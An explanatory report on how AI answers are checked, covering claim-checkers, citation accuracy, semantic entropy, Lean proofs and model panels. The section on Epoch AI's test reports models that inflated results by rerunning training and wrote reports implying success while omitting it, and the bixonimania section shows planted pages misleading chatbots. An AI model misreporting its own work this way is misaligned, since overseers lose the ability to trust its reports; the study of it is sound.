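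| The Gull Island ferry carries 12 cars | Operator's website agrees | Supported | Kept |

The supported share is the number of supported claims divided by the number checked:

3 ÷ 5 = 60%

This figure depends on how the checker divides and counts the claims. Leaving out the undecided claim would raise it to 75% (3 ÷ 4). Splitting the second claim in two, one about the port and one about the time, would make it 67% (4 ÷ 6). Shares of supported claims are therefore comparable only if the same checker produced them.

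### How well automated checkers do

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, compared their checker with earlier ones on 6,954 claims labelled by hand. EAVer is a small language model that groups claims about the same subject, searches for evidence only when unsure about a group, and reuses that evidence for related claims. The overall score in the table, out of 100, averages how well a checker identifies supported claims and how well it identifies unsupported ones.

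| Checker | Searches per answer | Overall score | Unsupported claims wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (2023) | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47.4% |
| SAFE (2024) | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| FIRE (2025) | 37.7 | 69.3 | 48.1% |
| VeriFastScore (2025) | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| EAVer (2026) | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 72.2 | 42.1% |

If 10 of 100 claims are unsupported, EAVer lets about four of those 10 through. That is a useful reduction, but passing such a check doesn't show that an answer is true. EAVer's makers ran the comparison themselves, and it doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better. Even without looking anything up, Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher overall than every older checker, though a model that checks from memory may have the same gaps as the model that wrote the answer.

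Each step can go wrong. Older checkers often split answers into redundant fragments. On a 100-point measure of how well the claims a checker extracted matched hand-labelled ones, FActScore scored 31 and EAVer 74. The measure compares wording, so it lowers the scores of checkers that rephrase claims. However, any claim a checker overlooks goes unchecked, and the pass rates in the table don't count these misses.

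A checker can find the right page and still misread it. Zheng and colleagues give the example "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922". Einstein received the 1921 prize in 1922, so relevant pages mention both years and are easy to misread. On another set of claims, EAVer was right about 85% of the time when its confidence was high and 80% when it was very low, but only 67% when it was in between. Zheng and colleagues suggest that half-familiar claims lead to searches that are too broad, while obscure names lead to precise ones. Search results may also show too little of a page, so the checker FaStFact collects longer passages, according to *ElementCheck* (2026).

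A checker may have enough evidence and still give the wrong verdict. Zheng and colleagues collected 794 such cases, and in about half of them the checker had passed an unsupported claim. They then used the cases for further training. This reduced the share of unsupported claims that one version of EAVer passed, from 38.5% to 34.2%.

The cost of checking claims has fallen much faster than the error rate. SAFE can need 13 calls to a language model or search engine for one claim: two to prepare it, five to write search queries, five to run them and one to reach a verdict. At an invented price of one cent per search, checking 10 million answers a day would cost about $10.7 million with SAFE and $314,000 with EAVer, excluding the cost of running the models. A company could plausibly afford to use EAVer for medical questions, though perhaps not for every question about films.

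### Retrieval and citations

Many chatbots also use outside evidence before they answer. In retrieval, the system turns the user's question into a search, fetches some pages and gives passages from them to the model, which writes an answer with links. This can supply facts that are newer than the model's training data, and it gives readers sources to check. In the NOHARM tests, clinical tools that search the medical literature gave safer advice than general chatbots.

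The model still writes the sentences, and it can link a sentence to a page that doesn't support it. Before relying on a citation, a reader needs to know whether the page exists, supports the sentence, and is accurate.

### Does the cited page exist?

Software can easily check whether the links a model gives lead to real pages. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten systems, most of them from 2025 or earlier. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links didn't open. Between 3% and 13% of all links didn't open and also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. These links had probably never existed, though some may have been real pages that the archive never saved.

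Research agents, which carry out long research tasks, invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for ordinary chatbots with search. Google's agent accounts for the entire difference. It invented 13.3% of its links, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%, so these figures don't show that research agents in general invent more links.

In a separate test on questions from 32 fields, 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's citations in mathematics had dead links, compared with 17.4% in medicine.

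Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their answers. The share of links confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two. For another 10% to 20% of links, the tool gave no clear result, often because a website blocked it, but most of a sample of these were fine. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that it had flagged as broken, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction.

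A reader who clicks a dead link can see that the citation may be wrong, but an invented reference without a link, such as a court case in a legal filing, takes more work to detect.

### Does the page say what the answer claims?

Current systems do much worse here. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports on 130 questions. Software extracted each sentence with its citation and fetched the cited page. A language model then judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows six of the models.

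| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The last column probably makes the citations look worse than they are. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, even if it was meant for only some of them. The judge also failed any claim it was unsure about. Even so, a working link to a page on the right subject appears to be weak evidence that the page supports the sentence.

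Onweller and colleagues varied how many times two of the models could use their tools, from 2 to 150. As the number rose, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links remained relevant. They suggest that the models mix up facts from different pages when they have too many to combine. If so, each sentence in a long report with a hundred links may deserve less trust than one in a short report with five.

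Newer models don't necessarily cite better. In the table, GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5. The accuracy of Google's AI Overviews rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*. But The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers whose links didn't fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%. Oumi used its own model to judge whether the linked pages supported each sentence.

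### Is the page right?

A citation can be real and accurately reported even when the source is false. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested this in 2024 by inventing bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Her team published two blog posts and two *preprints*, which are papers posted online before other experts have reviewed them. She describes the experiment in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

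The team made the papers absurd on purpose. The lead author's name means "the Lying Loser", and neither his university nor its city exists. The methods section described 50 made-up participants and stated that the whole paper was made up. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

Chatbots nevertheless presented the condition as real. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched the condition. Training a model takes months, so these early answers probably came from live web searches. The first preprint went online only in late April, so some answers may have drawn on the blog posts alone.

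Some of the questions named bixonimania, which can lead a model to assume that it exists. When Osmanovic Thunström gave only the symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time at a screen. She doesn't report how many questions her team asked or how often the chatbots went wrong, and those chatbots are now old. The experiment does show that a handful of planted pages can be enough to make a chatbot suggest an invented condition.

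People made the same mistake. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes, cited one of the fake papers. The medical journal *Cureus* published the study after peer review, then withdrew it in March 2026 over three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease" (*Retraction*, 2026). The researchers disagreed with the decision.

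An automated checker could easily have marked the claim "bixonimania is a skin condition" as supported. By late 2024 it could have found blog posts, two papers and a peer-reviewed article that agreed with one another, but all of them traced back to a single team in Gothenburg. Counting sources would have raised the checker's confidence in the false claim. Reading the papers in full would have exposed this hoax, because the team admitted it in them, but a real fraudster would leave out the admission.

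Rating sources helps only a little. Ceron and colleagues scored the credibility of the websites that chatbots cited, but a rating for a whole website is a poor guide to any one paper on it. It would have been more useful to look for the condition in a reference that should list it, such as the World Health Organization's official classification of diseases. Its absence there would be good evidence that a supposedly established illness isn't real, though a newly discovered illness would be missing too.

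### Running code, recalculating and looking things up

People can check some claims without relying on written sources. For example, a programmer can check whether a model's program correctly counts the days between two dates by running it. There are two days from 28 February to 1 March 2024, because 2024 was a leap year, so a program that returns one day is wrong, however convincing the model's explanation is. Programmers usually run these checks in a test environment, a separate copy of the system where a failure does no damage.

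A test covers only what somebody thought to test. At Meta, a trial run on a copy of the system might have shown that the agent's advice solved the engineer's original problem. It would have revealed the exposed data only if somebody had also checked who could open the files afterward.

A reader can also check a figure by recalculating it. If an answer gives a rent increase from $1,200 to $1,500 as 20%, dividing the $300 increase by $1,200 shows that it is 25%. The arithmetic can't show whether the old rent was $1,200.

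For some facts, an official register is the best evidence available. A register of doctors can settle whether somebody has a licence, since the licence exists only if the authority has granted it. But it doesn't show whether the doctor is any good, just as a software package's presence in a public directory doesn't show that the package is safe.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has the strongest check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a *formal proof* as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a computer language for writing such proofs. Its kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a mistaken argument fails however fluent it is.

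On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It has 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Mathlib is a large library of mathematics in Lean that human experts check.

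The certification rests on four findings:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year before the proof.
2. The code compiles, which means that Lean can process all of it without errors. Dozens of people confirmed this on their own machines.
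3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge's code proves.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did several other checkers that different people had written in different programming languages.

The extra checkers guard against a fault in Lean itself, which had a bug in its kernel earlier in 2026. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. They worked from an exported copy of the proof so malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere.

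*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs some of these checks. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof hadn't assumed what it was meant to show. One independent checker went through the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had found the proof. The checkers are fixed programs that anybody can run again, and many people did, so this connection hardly matters here, though it would be a serious conflict of interest in most fields.

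### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about mathematics in Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean leaves out "positive". Lean accepts the resulting statement as well-formed, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

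Nobody could prove that version, so people would notice the mistake. A misstatement that is true but too easy to prove is more dangerous. If somebody accidentally limited the theorem to n = 4, Lean would correctly accept a proof of the case Fermat proved in the 17th century, and a careless reader might think that Lean had verified the whole theorem.

The Lean code released with a paper doesn't always match the paper's main claim. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, many of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. Anyone who assumed that every result with Lean code had been checked would have been wrong about one in eight.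 The three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code.

Checking the statement can be a large job. Mathlib already had the definitions needed to state the Riemann hypothesis, but a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of additional code. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement it proves depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that nobody its author had met claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions.

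A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An AI system that translates a paper into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved, but the written argument may contain a mistake. That matters to a mathematician who wants to learn from the paper or reuse one of its steps.

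Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can reliably resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. The result covers all possible texts, so an expert can still read a short statement and see that it is right.

For software, people also have to check that the simplified model described by the proof matches the program that runs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that AI systems find real bugs when they translate programs into Lean, but point out that a proof covers only its own model and specification. They work for a company that sells this kind of verification, but the point holds regardless. According to Lean's website, Amazon's cloud business proves security properties of a Lean model of Cedar, its language for access rules, then tests whether the real code behaves like the model.

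### Claims with no ready check

Few questions people ask a chatbot have answers that can be checked as strictly as a Lean proof, and some have no outside evidence to search for. A forecast, for example, can't be checked against the outcome until the event happens. Even then, if a model gives a 70% chance that house prices will fall next year and they rise, the 70% may still have been right. Somebody could judge the model's calibration from a few hundred such forecasts, but a buyer who has to decide this month can check only the facts behind the forecast, such as last year's prices.

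Judgements are hard to check against outside evidence. In one request that Ceron and colleagues collected, a person asks whether having a courthouse wedding first makes the later ceremony less special. A checker could confirm the legal rules for courthouse weddings, but that would not answer the person's question.

Questions about private facts have correct answers, but the checker often can't access them. A web search won't show how a company has set up its servers or the results of a patient's last blood test. Giving the checker access to internal records would help if the records are right. A checker that used Amazon's outdated wiki would have marked the bad advice as supported.

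Claim-by-claim checking doesn't detect omissions. Suppose drivers have to book the Gull Island ferry a day ahead. The corrected paragraph doesn't mention this, but its supported share is still 100%, and a driver who relies on it gets turned away. To notice the gap, the checker would need a list of what a good answer should contain. NOHARM could count omissions because its answer key was such a list, but nobody has written one for most of the questions people ask.

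## Can a model's errors be caught without outside evidence?

Software can catch some of a model's errors without outside evidence, mainly those the model makes when it is guessing. A model that is guessing tends to change its answer when asked again, and its internal signals may also indicate uncertainty. A falsehood the model learned as fact usually gives no such sign, and comparing its answer with a second model's may also miss the error, because both may have learned the same falsehood. These methods are still useful where outside evidence doesn't exist or takes too long to find.

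### Asking the same question ten times

In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, each model answered twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. More samples give a finer measure of doubt. The best-known measure, *semantic entropy*, comes from a paper in *Nature*, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). The software puts one question to the model several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary, and groups the answers that mean the same thing. It then calculates:

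semantic entropy = −Σ p log p

Here p is a group's share of the answers, and the sum covers all the groups. Suppose someone asks when a small town's bridge opened, and seven of ten answers mean 1932, two mean 1934 and one means 1929. With natural logarithms, which give a result in units called nats, the entropy is:

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

If all ten answers have the same meaning, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is zero because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The entropy is highest, at ln 10 (about 2.30), when all ten differ in meaning. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which would be 0.35 for the bridge example.

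If the bridge opened in 1923 but the model answers 1932 all ten times, the entropy is still zero, as it would be if all ten answers were correct. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that the method detects confabulations, their term for wrong answers that are arbitrary. It will therefore tend to miss popular myths and outdated facts, which a model can repeat as consistently as correct answers.

Ten samples can also fail to reveal a model's uncertainty. A model that gives its usual answer 90% of the time has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of giving that answer in all ten samples.

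The entropy depends heavily on how the software decides whether two answers mean the same thing. Usually a small language model tests whether each answer implies the other. "It opened in 1932" implies "it opened in the 1930s", but not the reverse, so the software puts them in separate groups. This raises the entropy even though the answers don't conflict. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) instead converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose similarity exceeds 0.75. It uses this method because it works in many languages, and native speakers helped to choose the cutoff. A cutoff that suits general questions might still put "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" in the same group.

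Long answers need another adaptation, because two essays on the same subject never mean exactly the same thing. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) takes one claim at a time and sorts 25 fresh answers by whether they support it, contradict it or leave it open. The claim's score is the entropy of the split among these three groups. A claim scores zero whenever all 25 answers fall in the same group, because the formula measures only how far the answers disagree with one another. A claim they all contradict therefore scores the same as one they all support, and so does an invented detail that none of them mentions. A practical tool would also have to check which group is largest.

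A review of medical uses, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports that semantic entropy found errors more reliably than the probabilities a model gives to single words. Those probabilities can be low because the facts are uncertain or because several phrasings would fit. For example, a model may split the probability between "opened" and "was completed" while giving a high probability to one year.

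However, sampling ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computing as generating one. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that needs only one answer. It combines the model's average uncertainty over the words of the answer with its highest uncertainty at any point. Tests on eight sets of questions and ten models found no statistically significant difference between this score and methods that take many samples. If that holds up in ordinary use, there is little reason to sample ten answers.

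The score that takes less computation needs the model's word probabilities, which some companies don't provide. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a workaround, in which software runs the answer through a second, openly available model and measures that model's uncertainty. But the uncertainty may be high only because the second model has less information about the subject or because the style is unfamiliar to it.

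### Stated confidence and internal signals

Asking a model how sure it is takes almost no effort. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, states 90% confidence in half of them and 60% in the rest, and is right exactly that often. Then 250 claims are wrong, and 200 of those are in the less confident half. Checking only that half finds 80% of the errors with half the work. If the model had stated 75% confidence in every claim, its confidence would not have helped anyone decide which claims to check first.

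Higher stated confidence doesn't always mean a claim is more likely to be right. EAVer, the claim checker in the previous section, was right more often when its confidence was very low than when it was moderate, so a user who checked its least confident verdicts first would not have started with the ones most likely to be wrong. The same model also generates the confidence figure as text, so training that rewards a confident manner could raise the figure without improving the answers.

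A *probe* is a small classifier whose input is the model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, rather than what the model writes. The simplest kind multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is wrong. To find the weights, researchers usually need answers that they have already marked as right or wrong. Marking them requires outside evidence, but the finished probe runs without it.

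*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises several results of this kind. Slobodkin and colleagues found signs that models represent a question as unanswerable even while making up an answer to it. This fits with the signal that Nguyen and colleagues measured before the first word of a reply. Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy. The probes avoid the repeated sampling and keep most of that measure's ability to detect errors. In 2025, Han and colleagues extended probes to long answers.

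A probe's ability to catch errors is limited by what it is trained to predict. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy should give a low score to an error the model repeats consistently, because consistent answers had low scores in its training data. A probe trained on answers labeled right or wrong could do better if the model's activations differ between repeating a myth and stating a fact. But if the model has learned the myth as a fact, there may be no difference to detect.

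Probes may also fail on new subjects. A probe trained on questions about footballers, where the model is mostly wrong about obscure players, could score well just by recognising unfamiliar names. That would hardly help with drug doses, where the drug may be familiar and only the number is wrong. A hospital should give little weight to an accuracy figure from questions like those in the training set, and ask for a test on a subject that the developers left out of the probe's training. Semantic entropy has an advantage here because it needs no marked answers, and Farquhar and colleagues designed it for kinds of question that nobody had prepared for. Anyone who can query a model can also use it, while a probe needs the model's activations, which only the maker can read if the model is closed.

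### When most flags are false alarms

Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms, because most claims are true. Suppose it examines 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. It catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. That makes 40 correct flags and 95 wrong ones, so only 40 of its 135 flags (about 30%) are right, and it misses 10 false claims. In general:

share of flags that are right = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

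b is the share of claims that are false, s is the share of false claims the detector catches, and f is the share of true claims it wrongly flags. In the table, the detector stays the same and only b changes.

| False claims in 1,000 | Flags | Flags that are right | False claims missed | Error rate among unflagged claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 240 | 67% | 40 | 5.3% |
| 50 | 135 | 30% | 10 | 1.2% |
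| 10 | 107 | 7% | 2 | 0.2% |

So the flags become less trustworthy as the model improves, even though the detector hasn't changed. A stricter setting makes the flags more trustworthy but misses more errors. If the detector flagged only 2% of true claims and caught only half of the false ones, 25 of 44 flags would be right in the middle case, but it would miss 25 errors instead of 10.

Whether 30% is good enough depends on how the flags are used. They work well for choosing which claims a person should check. If each claim takes two minutes, checking the 135 flagged claims takes four and a half hours and finds four-fifths of the errors, while checking all 1,000 takes 33 hours. The flags work much less well if software deletes every flagged claim, because it removes 95 true statements along with 40 false ones, and in medical advice a deleted true statement may be the warning that the patient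 needed. Showing the flags to readers is also a problem, because about seven in ten would mark a true claim, and people often stop heeding a system that gives many false alarms.

The 10 missed claims are unlikely to be typical. If the detector measures the model's uncertainty, it will mostly miss false claims in which the model has high confidence, and readers may well believe those. Catching 80% of the errors could then prevent less than 80% of the harm. Adding a second detector may not help much, because two detectors that measure the same model's uncertainty would often miss the same claims. If each missed 20% of false claims independently, both would miss only 4%, or two claims out of 50.

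### A second model, or five

A different model at least doesn't repeat the first one's random guesses. The three chatbots that explained PGGB gave three different wrong answers, so comparing any two of them would have revealed an error. But Copilot and Gemini both presented the invented disease bixonimania as real, and Grok and ChatGPT both accepted the same fake picture of a human chain, so comparing answers in those cases would have made the error look better supported.

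Panels of models have the same weakness. Suppose five models vote on whether a claim is false, and each misses 20% of false claims. If their mistakes are independent, the majority misses only about 6% of false claims. If instead half of each model's misses are myths that fool all five, and the rest are independent, the majority misses about 11%. Adding a hundred more models of the same kind couldn't bring that below 10%.

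*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026), from the European Commission's research centre, describes a panel of five models that judges medical answers. The paper cites the NOHARM benchmark, but the system is otherwise unconnected with it. A small model, Ministral-14B, answered 3,000 medical questions, mostly from exams. The panel then scored each of the 2,849 answers that weren't blank from 0 to 1 for seven kinds of harm, such as false information, needless expense and pressure on the patient's choices. The system took the median of the five scores for each kind of harm and marked the answer as "critical" if any median reached 0.4.

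It flagged 13.4% of answers to questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, 9.0% on an Indian entrance exam and 2.9% on research abstracts. False information was the most common reason in all three sets.

Nobody knows how many of those flags were right, because no doctor reviewed the answers. The exam questions have official solutions, so Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa could have tested whether the panel flagged wrong answers more often than right ones, but they didn't measure Ministral's accuracy. The threshold is also questionable. In the jurors' instructions, a score up to 0.5 meant "acceptable", so some answers counted as critical although the jurors described only minor concerns.

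The jurors also used the scale very differently. Gemma 3 gave an average score of 0.158, more than twice Ministral's 0.072. Qwen2.5-Coder, a model for programming, scored false information at 0.40 times the panel's average, but scored psychological and economic harm above average. A median keeps one such juror from deciding the result, which is a good reason to prefer it to an average.

Ministral was the most lenient juror, and it was judging its own answers. In one case it scored an answer 0.30 for false information, while the other four jurors gave 0.50 or more. The median was 0.60, so the panel flagged an answer that Ministral alone would have passed on that point. But Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa say the flag may be a false alarm, since the jurors mainly objected that the answer didn't discuss alternative diagnoses.

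The scores of any two jurors had a correlation between 0.23 and 0.53, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. This measures how far jurors agree, including when both are right, and it can miss cases where both are wrong in different ways. To measure shared errors, researchers would need to count how often two models miss the same false claim in answers that experts have marked. If each model missed 20% of false claims and their errors were independent, both would miss the same claim 4% of the time. A rate well above that would mean that the second model adds less protection than it seems to.

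Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa also cite work by Verga and colleagues, in which a varied panel of smaller models judged better than one large model did on six datasets, at a seventh of the cost. A panel is probably a sensible way to choose which answers a person should read first. Its approval is weaker evidence that an answer is correct, particularly when the answer repeats a widespread belief that all the models could have learned from the same web pages.

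### Judging research proposals

Some judgements have no ground truth to compare with when they are made. A research group choosing between two projects, for example, can't know which would work better. The nearest substitute is the opinion of experienced people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used such opinions to test how well models judge proposals for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Discussion mattered a good deal, partly because some disagreements came from misreading the text. Agreement between researchers was about 53% before discussion, and 68% afterwards among those who said they were strongly confident. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

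On these pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time. The estimate for another human researcher is 77%, and guessing would give 50%. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, so even 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. Models' progress on those tests doesn't seem to have made them better at judging proposals, though a modest gain could go undetected with so few pairs.

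The human figure of 77% is also less reliable than it seems. Baig and colleagues took each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair, so different people may have scored the two proposals. Agreement was 83% where one researcher had scored both, but there were only 50 such pairs. But the filtering left the pairs on which the experts saw the clearest difference. Closer decisions, presumably common in practice, would be harder for both people and models.

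Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are among the same 92 pairs, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answers the question it was given, which could lead them to prefer a plan that answers the question closely to a more valuable one.

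A commenter on *TASTE* at LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers and the models. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. The models also had no discussion stage, though discussion had helped the researchers. More effort might well raise the models' scores, but the experts' preferences would still be opinions about which project is better, so a model that matched them perfectly would share the experts' mistakes.

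Models did much better on a test that let them see results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model designs experiments for a fixed research problem and sees the results before designing more, while a separate program does the coding. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempt with less than half the computing for experiments, an estimated advantage of 2.3 times (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). TASTE and TasteVal measure different skills on different problems, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. Still, a model in TasteVal can learn from a failed experiment that its idea was wrong, which it had no way to do in TASTE.

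### A model's account of its own work

When an agent has spent days on a project, people often read its own report first, and sometimes they read nothing else. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that shows why such a report can't serve as a check. The models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. Neither model had seen the published method.

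Sol and Fable 5 both failed and wrote reports that implied success. Sol's method seemed to achieve 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains that broke the rules of the task. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

Part of the apparent gain came from repeating almost the same training run and keeping the best result, which raises the reported score even if the method is useless. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true level. In the logs of their work, both models acknowledged that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its report mentioned the reruns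 only in passing, and Sol's report didn't mention its own at all.

The reports also described the new methods at length without making clear that the methods did little, and hardly acknowledged the older work behind them. Owen and Bye say the reports "weren't directly untrue". A checker that went through them claim by claim might therefore have found little to correct, because any deception lay in what the reports left out. Owen and Bye don't settle whether the models were cheating or confused.

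GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the published method in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding it. Its report did not mention the method, though the log shows that Astra had searched the project's code for the method's name.

Asking these models to review their own reports probably would not have helped, since the reports omitted relevant facts that were already in the logs. Epoch's staff found the problems by comparing the reports with the logs and working out how much of each gain was real. They had to do this for every result, which used up much of the time that automating the research was meant to save.

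## Who must check AI advice, and who answers for errors?

People and companies that pass on false AI answers at work are usually held responsible for them. Courts have penalised lawyers for filing invented citations, and a Canadian tribunal made an airline pay for its chatbot's mistake. The law is much less settled on whether the companies that build the models must also pay. Checking every answer would often not be worth the effort, so people have to decide which answers to check and how carefully.

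### When a check is worth its cost

The earlier example of a two-minute check assumed that checking finds every error, which few checks do. Let k be the cost of a check, p the chance that the answer contains a consequential error, d the chance that the check finds the error if there is one, and L the loss that finding it avoids. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the person pays k for certain and suffers the loss only if there is an error and the check misses it. The check is worthwhile if

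k + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

k < p × d × L

The table shows two cases with invented numbers. In the first, somebody asks a chatbot when a film came out. In the second, an engineer gets advice on changing a server setting and can test the change on a copy of the system first.

| | Film date | Server setting |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the check (k) | $0.50 | $500 |
| Chance of an error (p) | 5% | 2% |
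| Chance that the check finds it (d) | 95% | 60% |
| Loss avoided (L) | $2 | $200,000 |
| Value of the check (p × d × L) | about $0.10 | $2,400 |
| Worth doing? | No | Yes |

The answer about the film is more likely to be wrong, and there is a better way to check it, but the date matters too little to spend a minute looking it up.

The engineer can use the same rule to decide when to stop checking. After the trial on the copy, the chance that the setting is wrong has dropped to about 0.8%. A colleague who catches half of the remaining errors is worth about $810, a second about $405, and a third about $200. Each charges $300, so the engineer should ask two. This assumes that each colleague catches half of what the others missed. In practice they would probably miss many of the same errors, so the second would be worth less.

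American courts have used much the same formula to define carelessness since 1947, when Judge Learned Hand applied it to a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. An owner is negligent if they skip a precaution that would cost less than the probability of harm times its size. That includes harm to other people, which somebody deciding whether to check an AI answer may ignore. Legal liability is one way to make them count it.

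### How organisations check

Expert review before release stops errors before they reach anyone, so it suits advice whose effects can't be undone, such as a prescription. It is also the most expensive check, because an expert has to look at every case. Testing a technical change on a copy of the system can also catch errors before they do harm, and it costs less.

Many organisations require a second person to approve a risky step. This helps only if the second person has independent grounds for approving it. A colleague who reads the AI's confident explanation and the first person's conclusion may well agree with both. If that colleague is given the original question and the source documents, they will take longer but should find more errors.

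Reviewing a sample of answers takes less work than reviewing all of them. It can show that a system has started to do worse, but it doesn't protect someone who receives a wrong answer that wasn't in the sample.

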